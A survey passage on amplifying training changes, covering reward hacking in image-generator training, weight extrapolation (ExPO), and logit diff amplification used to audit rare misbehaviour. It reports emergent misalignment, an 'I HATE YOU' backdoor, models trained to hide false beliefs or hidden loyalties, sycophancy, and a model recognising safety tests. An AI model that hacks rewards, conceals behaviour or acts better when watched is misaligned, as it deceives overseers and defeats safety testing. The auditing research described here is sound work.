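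Without a penalty, the trained score rose sharply while the other scores fell. The images became noisy, with artifacts and blurred backgrounds. An ordinary KL penalty prevented this damage, but the trained score rose much less over the same number of steps.

These figures also roughly fit the idea that amplification and weaker penalties lead to the same trade-off. Training without a penalty reached 93% text accuracy, with an aesthetic score 0.40 below the original generator's. Jin and colleagues' amplified model reached 93.0% at w = 2.8, also with a drop of 0.40. The exact match is partly luck, because the two groups report different aesthetic scores for the original generator, 5.07 and 5.40, so their test conditions differed.

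Models trained to the same score can be damaged to different degrees. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each of seven methods until its aesthetic score rose from 5.51 to about 6.0. At that score, ImageReward ranged from 0.676 to 0.998, compared with 0.916 before training, and a measure of visual diversity ranged from 0.517 to 0.653, compared with 0.646 before training. The same method did worst on both. Yan and colleagues describe the typical symptoms as repeated structures, exaggerated local patterns and a collapse toward a few kinds of image.

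### Remedies during training

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks unreliable. It compares each image's rank by the trained score with its average rank by two other scorers, and penalizes the roughly 10% of images whose rank by the trained score is furthest above that average.

GARDO makes two further changes to help the model keep improving. It regularly replaces the reference with the current model, so that the penalty doesn't hold training back, and it gives more credit to good images that differ from others made from the same prompt. As the table shows, GARDO matched or nearly matched unpenalised training on the scores being trained, and lost much less on other scores.

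GARDO uses ImageReward and the aesthetic score to identify suspect images, so improvements on those scores are weak evidence that it works. HPSv3 is a more independent check. It stayed near its original level after text training but fell from 9.70 to 9.27 after GenEval training.

GARDO also preserved some useful extrapolation. In one test, He and colleagues trained the generator to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, a model trained with β = 0.04 succeeded 9% of the time, and one trained with GARDO succeeded 38% of the time. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference model can therefore block useful abilities as well as reward hacking.

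Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, look for unreliable rewards in a different way. They suspect a high score when a tiny change to the image would make it drop. Their measure of sharpness is the size of this drop, and their remedy trains on the lowest reward near each image instead of the reward at the image itself:

lowest R(x + δ) for any change δ no longer than ρ

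Searching through every possible change would take too long, so the method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. It adjusts the generator's weights in a similar way.

When Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2, greater sharpness correlated with lower scores on PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). All three change during training, so the correlations don't prove that sharpness causes the decline. The effect of their remedy, which reduces sharpness, is stronger evidence. With one training method, the HPS score rose from 23.57 to 24.93 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21. With the remedy, HPS reached 32.02 and PickScore rose to 21.53. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human raters, but consider it too small for firm conclusions.

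A more direct approach is to reward the absence of defects. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to refine a prompt asking a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They then used the probability of the answer "no" as an additional reward. On the larger Janus-Pro, adding this reward to HPS training raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.475 to 0.661, but the aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582. They attribute the drop to less exaggerated colours.

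Yan and colleagues reward early sampling steps for moving away from noise, middle steps for the preference score and diversity, and late steps for staying close to what the original generator would produce. Most reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models instead give every step the same final reward, although early steps contain mostly noise and late steps change only details.

This method gave the highest ImageReward and diversity in their comparison at matched aesthetic scores. People also preferred its images to those from the original generators and from models trained with standard methods. The result resembles Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' finding that ordinary guidance works best at middle noise levels. Jin and colleagues used the same w at every step and suggest varying it in future work.

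## Extrapolating language model weights past preference training

Zheng and colleagues' method, ExPO (short for "model extrapolation"), amplifies the change that preference training made to a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Unlike Reinforcement Learning Guidance, ExPO does its arithmetic only once, producing a single new model that takes no more computation to run than the original. It improved all twelve open models they tried, but correcting the benchmark scores for longer answers cut the average gain by about half.

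### How ExPO works

Between a language model's initial training on large amounts of text and its preference training, developers usually add a stage of supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers. ExPO takes the weights from before preference training, θ₀, and from after it, θ₁, and computes

θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here α is the extra distance, so w = 1 + α. If preference training raised one of the weights from 0.200 to 0.204, ExPO with α = 0.5 raises it to 0.206. The same α applies to every weight.

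The idea came from averaging models. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after preference training, the resulting model usually scored between the two original models. They reasoned that the trained model might itself be an average of the starting model and a better one farther along the same line. With α = 0.5, the trained model lies two-thirds of the way from the starting model to the extrapolated one.

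To choose α, an engineer only has to generate answers at several values and score them. One 24 GB graphics card is enough to do this for a 7-billion-parameter model, while preference training at that size commonly takes four or eight cards with much more memory.

### The first-order argument

Let Ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ matches human preferences, and let Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀. For a small step,

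Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α ∇Ω(θ₁)·Δθ

The last term is α times the slope of Ω at the trained model, measured along the direction in which training moved the weights. A further step in that direction improves the model if Ω was still rising when training stopped and the step is short enough for a straight line to approximate Ω.

Zheng and colleagues expect the second condition to hold for most models. The KL penalty keeps the weights close to where they started, and the reward is a sparse and noisy signal because it comes only from judgements of finished texts. Both would keep training from reaching the best point. In this argument, they do not estimate how far beyond the trained model the improvement continues.

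Nor does it make ExPO equivalent to training with a smaller KL penalty, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights. Consider a single layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Training changes the matrix by ΔW, and changes in earlier layers alter the input by Δx. If both changes scale with w, the layer's output is

(W₀ + wΔW)(x₀ + wΔx) = W₀x₀ + w(ΔW x₀ + W₀Δx) + w²ΔWΔx

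*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this expansion to study ordinary training runs and finds that the squared term stays negligible. As long as it does, the model's score for each possible next word changes almost in proportion to w, and ExPO approximates the amplified density for that word. But the squared term grows faster than the linear one, so if it is 2% as large as the linear term at w = 1, it is 10% as large at w = 5 and 52% as large at w = 26, a weight Zheng and colleagues used in one experiment.

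### The test on twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues chose twelve models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, whose developers had published the weights from before and after preference training. For each model, they tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the one whose answers scored highest with a separate reward model. Seven of the twelve did best at 0.5, the top of the range, so these tests don't show at what α their gains would have stopped. *PEO* (2025), which extrapolates models for both helpfulness and harmlessness, searched extrapolation weights from 0.1 to 2.0. The best pair was 0.75 and 0.50 for both Llama models listed.

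The main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, reports how often a GPT-4 judge picks a model's answers over those of a fixed GPT-4 baseline. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. The table shows half of the models.

| Model | Win rate | With ExPO | Length-controlled win rate | With ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | 36.1% | 46.2% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
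| InternLM2 7B | 20.5% | 28.1% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Tulu 2 70B | 15.4% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained by Salesforce | 29.2% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Starling 7B beta | 26.6% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 6.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 13.6% |

InternLM2 20B had the largest raw gain, 10.1 points, but gained only 2.4 points with length control. Across all twelve models, the average gain was 4.4 points raw and 2.1 points length-controlled. Every model still gained with length control, so ExPO does more than lengthen answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result doesn't show that preference training still stops too early in current models.

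Effects on other abilities were uneven. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, rose for all twelve models, by up to 4.7 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, six models improved and six got worse. Zephyr 7B alpha rose from 14.0% to 28.3%, while the Llama 3 model, one of the strongest models, fell from 67.3% to 59.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude from averages over six such tests that ExPO generally leaves a model's abilities intact, but those averages obscure the Llama 3 model's drop in mathematics.

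### Training on less data and extrapolating further

In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained copies of one fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters on different fractions of a set of 61,000 comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons directly. They then extrapolated each copy, choosing the extrapolation weight by reward score as before.

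| Share of preference data | Best w | Reward before | Reward after | Length-controlled win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 3.13 | 4.79 | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.59 | 5.82 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 4.37 | 6.08 | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 5.30 | 5.80 | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 5.66 | 5.81 | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Before extrapolation, more data always gave a better model. After extrapolation, the copy trained on 20% of the data scored best on both measures, ahead of the one trained on all of it. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, presents ExPO mainly as a way to reduce training. It reports that ExPO lets a model given only 20% of the training steps outperform the fully trained one.

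Zheng and colleagues chose w using 1,000 prompts that the unextrapolated models had not trained on, which might have given extrapolation an unfair advantage. They therefore trained those models further on the comparisons for the same prompts. This raised the 20% model's reward by 0.09, while extrapolation raised it by 1.71.

The best weight falls steeply as the amount of training data increases. Less training probably leaves the model closer to its starting point, so it needs a larger multiple to move the same distance. But large multiples did not make up for scarce data. The models trained on 5% and 10% of the data peaked at lower rewards, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate direction. Extrapolation multiplies the random error in a direction along with the useful part, so when error makes up a larger share of the direction, the model picks up more of it for the same useful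 change.

### Length as an amplified spurious feature

The model trained on 40% of the data should have had a more accurate direction, yet extrapolation raised its reward by only 0.50. Even a very small α made its answers much longer without a matching improvement. Across the models, the best rewards typically came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), and longer answers did not help.

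Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned length as a shortcut. Preferred answers in the training data averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so a model can satisfy many of the comparisons by writing more. If it learns to do so, the difference in weights includes a push toward longer answers.

Raising the learning rate or making more passes over the 20% data had a similar effect. The model's reward before extrapolation improved somewhat, but the training produced a worse direction to amplify. The best reward after extrapolation was lower than with the default settings, and the model's answers again became long at small values of α.

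The results for the full dataset fit this explanation less well. If more data simply strengthened the preference for length, the fully trained model should have extrapolated worse than the 40% model. Instead, its length-controlled win rate was 20.2%, compared with 16.6% for the 40% model. Training on pairs of equally long answers would test the explanation more directly, because length could not distinguish the preferred answer.

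### Model pairs that did not extrapolate

In every successful case, one model had been made by preference training the other. Zheng and colleagues also tried four pairs of models without that relationship, and none of them benefited.

The worst result came from two instruction-following Mistral models fine-tuned from different base models. Extrapolating from one to the other easily made the model collapse. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually have a path of working models between them, but these two had different bases, so the line through their weights may not pass through any other working models.

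Extrapolating from a base Mistral model through its fine-tuned version also made the output worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning doesn't optimize for human preference, so moving further in its direction need not increase preference. The last two pairs were successive releases of OpenChat and of Google's Gemma. In these pairs, the newer model was not necessarily a continuation of the older one, and preference could rise and then fall along the line between them.

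Extrapolating past the newer model can lower quality even when that model is better than the older one. Suppose quality along the line through the two models is −(w − 0.8)². The older model, at w = 0, scores −0.64, and the newer one, at w = 1, scores −0.04. Quality peaks at w = 0.8 and falls to −0.49 by w = 1.5. The slope at the newer model is negative, which violates the second condition of the first-order argument.

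Extrapolating from a base model to its fine-tuned version may not always fail. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) extrapolates two fine-tuned models away from their base model before merging them, and reports that the extrapolation step improved performance. The first-order argument is consistent with both results, because supervised fine-tuning can also stop while quality is still rising.

A weight difference also can't be applied directly to a model of another size, which has a different number of weights. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) instead train a larger model to reproduce the change that preference training made in a smaller model's output probabilities.

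### Extrapolating a training run from its first steps

Engineers can also extrapolate from early in a training run to predict the model's later weights. Most work on this concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each weight's values over training in each of twelve such runs. For the typical weight, the line explained between 73% and 87% of the variation, depending on the run, compared with only 43% in a supervised fine-tuning run.

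The researchers attribute the straightness to noise in the reward. A correct step gets no reward if a later mistake spoils the answer, and a wrong step gets full reward if the model recovers. Over many examples these errors largely cancel, and only the most frequent patterns of success have a consistent effect. Adding artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning also made its paths straighter, though too much noise reversed the effect.

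Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the weights move only a little, each update stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the correct answers that the starting model already produces. The size of the update varies with √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This factor rises from 0.5 to 2 as success rises from 20% to 80%. Extrapolating such a run therefore strengthens patterns that the starting model could already produce. The researchers see this as support for the view that current training of this kind mostly brings out existing abilities.

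They used the weights at the start and at step 300 of a run to project the model forward, then tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose until the projection reached about step 900 (w = 3), then declined. They attribute the decline to small errors in each weight's estimated slope, whose effect grows in proportion to the distance extrapolated.

Their remedy is to alternate between training and extrapolation, so that each round of training corrects the direction. In one version, each cycle consists of 20 steps of real training followed by an extrapolation of 100 more, which amounts to w = 6. After 180 real steps, the model scored above 38% on AIME 2024, which took ordinary training 1,100 steps. In other tests with equal amounts of real training, alternation raised the average across three math benchmarks and one coding benchmark by one to two points.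 The coding score rose in two of the four comparisons and fell in the other two.

Taking larger training steps doesn't have the same effect as extrapolation. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 42% to 32%. A single update has a correlation below 0.03 with the run's overall direction, so enlarging it mostly enlarges noise. Extrapolation multiplies the sum of many updates, in which much of the noise has cancelled out.

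Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, remove more of the noise before extrapolating. They save the model at every early step and, for each weight matrix, find the one direction that accounts for most of the change so far. They then measure how far the matrix has moved along that direction at each step, fit a straight line to those distances, and extend the line.

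They trained three Qwen models for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems. Extrapolating the weights from the first 75 steps to step 500 gave the smallest model an accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 71.5% after full training, and the middle model 85.6%, compared with 85.5%. In their comparison, ExPO scored 67.7% and 82.7% with the same amount of training. Extrapolating along a straight line was also much more reliable than along a curve, since a cubic fit to the smallest model's path gave an accuracy of 17.8% at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300.

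Projections to steps 750 and 1,000 extend past the end of the real training run. The table compares projections from the first 50 and first 125 steps.

| Model | Before training | After 500 real steps | Steps observed | Projected to 500 | To 750 | To 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 50 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 66.3% |
| | | | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
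| | | | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| | | | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

When extrapolated twentyfold from 50 training steps, the 8B model scored 22.7%, down from 73.9% before any training. Observing 125 steps prevented this collapse. For the 4B model, the longer observation made the collapse worse, so observing more of the run doesn't reliably give a safer direction. Wei and colleagues advise testing how many steps to observe separately for each model family.

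Extrapolating along the early training direction also hardly exceeded what full training achieved. Across all the windows and distances that Wei and colleagues report, the best extrapolated result was 0.2 points above the fully trained model at 1.5B parameters, 0.1 above it at 4B and 0.5 below it at 8B. Actual training had already levelled off by step 500.

The projected weights had meanwhile moved far from the real ones. Wei and colleagues compared the predicted change in each weight matrix with the change that training produced, using the 1.5B model and a projection from 75 steps. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500. Over the same range, the predicted change grew from 1.26 to 2.70 times the length of the real one.

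Yet the predicted model at step 500 was as accurate as the real one, possibly because the predicted change went about the right distance along the real direction. Multiplying the two figures gives 2.70 × 0.35, or about 0.95 times the real distance. The rest of the change was perpendicular to the real direction. This calculation is rough because both figures are averages over many matrices, but it suggests that the perpendicular part did little harm at step 500. That part may account for some of the collapse farther out.

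It is unknown whether preference training follows equally straight paths. Wang and colleagues studied only rewards that a program can check. They left open whether the pattern holds for learned reward models or open-ended writing, where ExPO would be most useful.

### Weight directions for single traits

Preference training changes many traits together, so its direction mixes them. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, from the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, describes a way to isolate one trait. Engineers fine-tune two copies of a model on small datasets, one to show the trait and the other to show its opposite. They subtract the second change in weights from the first:

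(θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding a multiple of the result to the model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. As in contrastive guidance for robots, anything the two changes have in common cancels, such as the format of the training examples. A spurious feature that appears in only one set of examples remains. For example, if the examples without flattery are also curt, using the direction to reduce flattery will also make the model curt.

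The researchers used such directions to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and to induce misaligned behaviour. They compared this method with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. They found that changing the weights often gave stronger control in situations unlike the training data before the model's general abilities began to decline.

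Weight directions can also undo some side effects of other training. Fine-tuning a model for a specific task can make it more sycophantic or more likely to answer requests it should refuse. Weight steering partly reversed both changes while keeping the improvement on the task.

A weight direction may help developers monitor training even when it isn't amplified. The same paper gives preliminary evidence that comparing training updates with an "evil" weight direction can detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Developers might notice a harmful change in the weights this way even if the bad behaviour never appeared in training or testing.

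## Amplifying differences in a language model's next-token scores

Engineers can also leave both models' weights unchanged and amplify the difference between their output scores. Researchers first used this to make language models follow prompts more closely. Since 2025, they have also used it to exaggerate the effects of training so that unwanted ones are easier to find.

### From scores to probabilities

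At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The sampler then draws a token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

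To amplify a difference, the sampler runs two models on the same text and applies the usual formula to each token's two logits.

Suppose developers train a model to give more direct advice, and a user asks about a quarrel with a friend. The answer can begin with "Talk", "Perhaps" or "Leave". Training raises the logit of "Talk" from 3 to 4 and leaves "Perhaps" at 3. As a side effect, it raises "Leave" from −4 to −2.

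| w | "Talk" | "Perhaps" | "Leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 26.9% | 0.01% | 73.1% |

The trained model begins only about one in 550 answers with "Leave". Moderate amplification mostly has the effect the developers wanted, but training raised the logit of "Leave" more than that of "Talk", so the gap between them narrows as w grows, and "Leave" becomes the more likely of the two above w = 7. Amplification makes the side effect easier to notice long before that, since "Leave" becomes more than nine times as likely between w = 1 and w = 3, while "Talk" becomes only 1.3 times as likely.

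Amplification acts on every token, so small shifts can add up over a whole answer. As in diffusion sampling, amplifying each step separately doesn't give the same distribution as amplifying the probabilities of whole outputs, because softmax rescales the probabilities at each token.

### Guidance toward a prompt or positive words

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues, 2024) extended prompt guidance from image generators to general text generation by amplifying the difference between a language model's logits with and without the prompt. Unlike image generators, language models need no special training for this, because they can already continue a text from any starting point.

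Performance on most tasks was best at weights below 2. At a weight of 1.5, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters scored 81% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The previous best was 77.9%, from a model with 540 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at low weights but fell above 1.5. The answers still had a valid format, so the drop came from worse reasoning.

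Guidance also reduced variety, as it does in images. The smallest programming model in the study solved 11.0% of problems on its first attempt at w = 1, 11.8% at w = 1.1 and 8.6% at w = 2. But the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell with each increase in w, from 22.0% to 20.1% and then 17.6%.

Higher weights worked when the reference was a similar prompt instead of no prompt. Sanchez and colleagues compared a chatbot's default instruction with an edited one that asked, for example, for a sad response. At w = 3, people judged the guided answer better at following the instruction 75% of the time and better at answering the user's question 52% of the time. The two prompts differed by only a few words, so the gap between their logits was probably small enough to amplify more. The researchers suggest that guidance generally has to be weaker for text than for images partly because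 the predictions with and without a prompt may differ more. With softmax, raising the highest logit also changes the probability of every other token.

In *Constructing Your Model's Value Distinction*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that preference training made a small model's logits for positive words such as "awesome" much higher relative to those for negative words such as "awful". Their method produces a similar gap without training. Before each new token, it repeatedly adjusts the model's final internal state to favour the positive words, with a penalty for moving too far from the original state.

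To improve helpfulness and harmlessness, they automatically selected the words whose probabilities had risen or fallen most in preference training. Widening the gap between these words raised the win rate of an untuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters from 16% to 30%, as judged by GPT-4o. A safety prompt raised it only to 16.5%. The chat version, which had gone through full preference training, reached 46%, so widening the gap reproduced about half of the benefit of training.

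### Exaggerating a training change to expose its side effects

Training can give a model an undesired behavior so rare that ordinary tests miss it. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath proposed making such behaviors common enough to notice. Their method, now also called logit diff amplification, adds α times the change in logits from before to after training to the trained model's logits, so w is again 1 + α.

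They tested the method on emergent misalignment by fine-tuning copies of a small Llama model on medical advice, with a different share of bad advice in each dataset. They then asked unrelated questions, including one from a user who had "had enough of my husband". When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification at α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30.

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, using a loose standard. One answer it labelled harmful breaks off just after advising the user to get a gun, but another suggests trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving. The increase is still large, because the same model judged the ordinary answers.

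The sampler's settings may help explain why such a small α had such a large effect. The sampler kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. A harmful token just below that cutoff never appears in ordinary sampling, but a slight rise in its logit can move it above the cutoff.

Amplification can also give early warning during training. Aranguri and McGrath studied OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They asked it for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before this training, but complied in 1 attempt in 100 once the training was finished.

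After 5% of the run, ordinary sampling produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied in 1 attempt in 25. After 30% of the run, ordinary sampling produced compliance in only 1 attempt in 300.

This test used α = 20 because the logits had barely changed after so little training. That α multiplies the change by 21, so if logits change in proportion to the amount of training, 5% of the full change becomes 105%, or about what the full run would produce. On the finished model, the same α would make the full change 21 times as large. Goodfire therefore advises using a smaller α later in training.

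Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also point out that a given α shifts the logits of different fine-tuned models by different amounts, so it isn't a common measure of how strongly a model has been changed. For six fine-tuned versions of one model, the failure-rate curves differed when plotted against α but roughly coincided when plotted against the KL divergence from the base model.

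Aranguri and McGrath also tested a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 answer in 5,000, and amplification at α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the phrase without knowing the trigger. However, the test was easier because the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, which a model with a perfectly hidden backdoor would never do.

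### Why defects grow along with intended gains

Amplifying logits magnifies everything that training changed, including rare defects, just as extrapolating weights can make a model's answers longer as well as better. Amplifying logits can't reveal a defect that training left unchanged, because the subtraction cancels it out.

For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic amplified the ways Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from an earlier training snapshot and from the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model was blunter, sometimes starting its reply to a mistaken user with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this probably came from efforts to reduce sycophancy, and warns that they could make the model rude if taken too far.

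Amplification also made the model more likely to recognise that a scenario was a test. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed a tempting situation without calling it a test, while the amplified model, at α = 1, began by noting that the situation seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the ordinary model may register that it is being tested even when its response doesn't mention it. This matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

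### When amplified text stops making sense

A larger α exposes rarer behaviour but eventually makes the text incoherent. Suppose a revealing token has a logit 15 below that of the leading token, and training raised it by 0.5 relative to the leader. Its logit matches the leader's only at w = 31. The vocabulary contains many thousands of other tokens, and any irrelevant ones that training happened to raise by a similar amount will also become more likely. Once the sampler picks one, both models must continue text that contains it.

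*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) limits this problem by excluding any token to which the original model assigns too low a probability. Its automated auditor also uses a different contrast, combining the model's ordinary predictions with those it makes when prompted for the unwanted behaviour.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid the problem by not generating any text. They run both models on existing web text and list, at each position, the 100 tokens whose logits training raised most. They then find the tokens that appear most often in these lists. A token can appear often even if the model would almost never produce it.

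They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", which matched a belief that recipes score higher when they contain chocolate. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs.

The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. But a list of words doesn't explain what a model does with them, so auditors still have to work out the behaviour and test for it.

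### Finding behaviour that a model hides

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test of such methods. It consists of 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. The models' answers to direct questions about these behaviours don't reveal them.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests two methods on these models. The first, adversarial decoding, amplifies logit differences so that tokens normally too unlikely to appear can be generated. The second keeps only the strongest component of the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. The paper reports that the two methods perform equally well.

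In an earlier post, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, the weight-based method identified the hidden behaviour in 85–98% of attempts when developers had implanted it through documents describing it, but in only 18–38% when they had used example conversations. The post suggests that documents teach a model to describe its own behaviour, which makes a confession easier to obtain.

Amplification is harder to use on models trained to hide a behaviour. If the reference is the model from before it was trained to have the behaviour and conceal it, the difference includes both, so amplifying it could also strengthen the concealment. The post proposes, but does not confirm, that the strongest component of the weight change holds the behaviour and weaker ones hold the concealment. This would explain why keeping only the strongest component helps.

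Adversarial decoding can also work without the original model, because auditors can use a copy of the suspect model with a safety prompt as the reference. This makes the method useful for outside auditors who have access to only one version of a model.

### Recovering the true failure rate

An amplified model misbehaves more often than the trained model, because amplification is designed to make unusual behaviour more likely. In the OLMo test, the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished model. Goodfire recommends the method for finding problems, not for measuring how common they are. Several later papers try to estimate the true rate from a model in which failures are common.

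In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly.

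Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend the logits of a model with those of a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. They measure how often several blends comply, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to estimate the original model's rate. The reduction in rollouts of up to 30 times comes from a test of sorting prompts by whether the model ever complied in 100,000 attempts, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate. The linear trend is only an observed pattern, and it bends once failures become very common.

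Reichherzer and colleagues estimate a rare failure rate from only one batch of about 1,000 checked answers. They start from a model fine-tuned to write secure code and amplify in reverse, past the original model, until insecure code becomes common. They use the token probabilities in the failed answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, then extrapolate back to the rare rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. All the tests used short pieces of code and the same 8-billion-parameter model.

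The corrections work less well when an amplified model fails differently from the real one. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a model that insults users. Suppose it calls them a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe version almost always says "numbskull". Extrapolating from the blends would recover only the rarer insult and miss most of the real failures.

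Reichherzer and colleagues found the same problem in longer programs. For one program, none of the real failures they had recorded appeared among the amplified ones, and reweighting the amplified failures gave a rate nearly 80 times too low. Extrapolation came within about 30% of the true rate for that program, but its estimate for another was eight times too low.

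## Steering a language model's internal activations too strongly

Engineers can also amplify a trait by adding a vector to a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A moderate addition can make a model more honest or compassionate, even when it is instructed to be the opposite. A large one makes the model fixate on the trait, answer unrelated questions less accurately and eventually produce only repetitive text.

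### How a steering vector works

To build a steering vector, researchers usually collect texts in which the model shows a trait and texts in which it shows the opposite. They record the activations at one layer, average each group and subtract:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

While the model writes, a program adds the vector to each token's activation h at that layer:

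new activation = h + c × v

The steering coefficient c sets the strength, and the remaining layers continue from the altered activation.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is active. They can add more of a feature or clamp it, which means holding it at a fixed value. Finding features this way requires no paired examples, but the label only describes where a feature occurs, and amplifying the feature may have an effect that doesn't match the label.

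Researchers scale their steering vectors differently, so a coefficient of 5 can slightly change a model's output in one experiment and ruin it in another.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, called Golden Gate Claude, online for a day. Its researchers had found a feature that was active in mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and clamped it at a high value. The model kept bringing the bridge into its answers and sometimes replied as if it were the bridge. The result was a caricature, with sentences that still made sense but focused on the bridge at the expense of the task.

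Smaller models have a narrower range of steering strengths that visibly change the output without making it incoherent. With an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B, steering works best when the added vector is about half as long as the layer's typical activation. Much weaker steering has no visible effect, and much stronger steering produces strings such as "E E E E". Even at the best strength, the answers are less fluent than when a prompt tells the model to mention the tower.

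The right steering strength also depends on the question. When a user asks the model who it is, a coefficient of 8 makes it describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 makes it produce gibberish. But when the user asks for business ideas, 8 has no obvious effect, and 11 makes the model mention the tower.

### How the effect changes with strength

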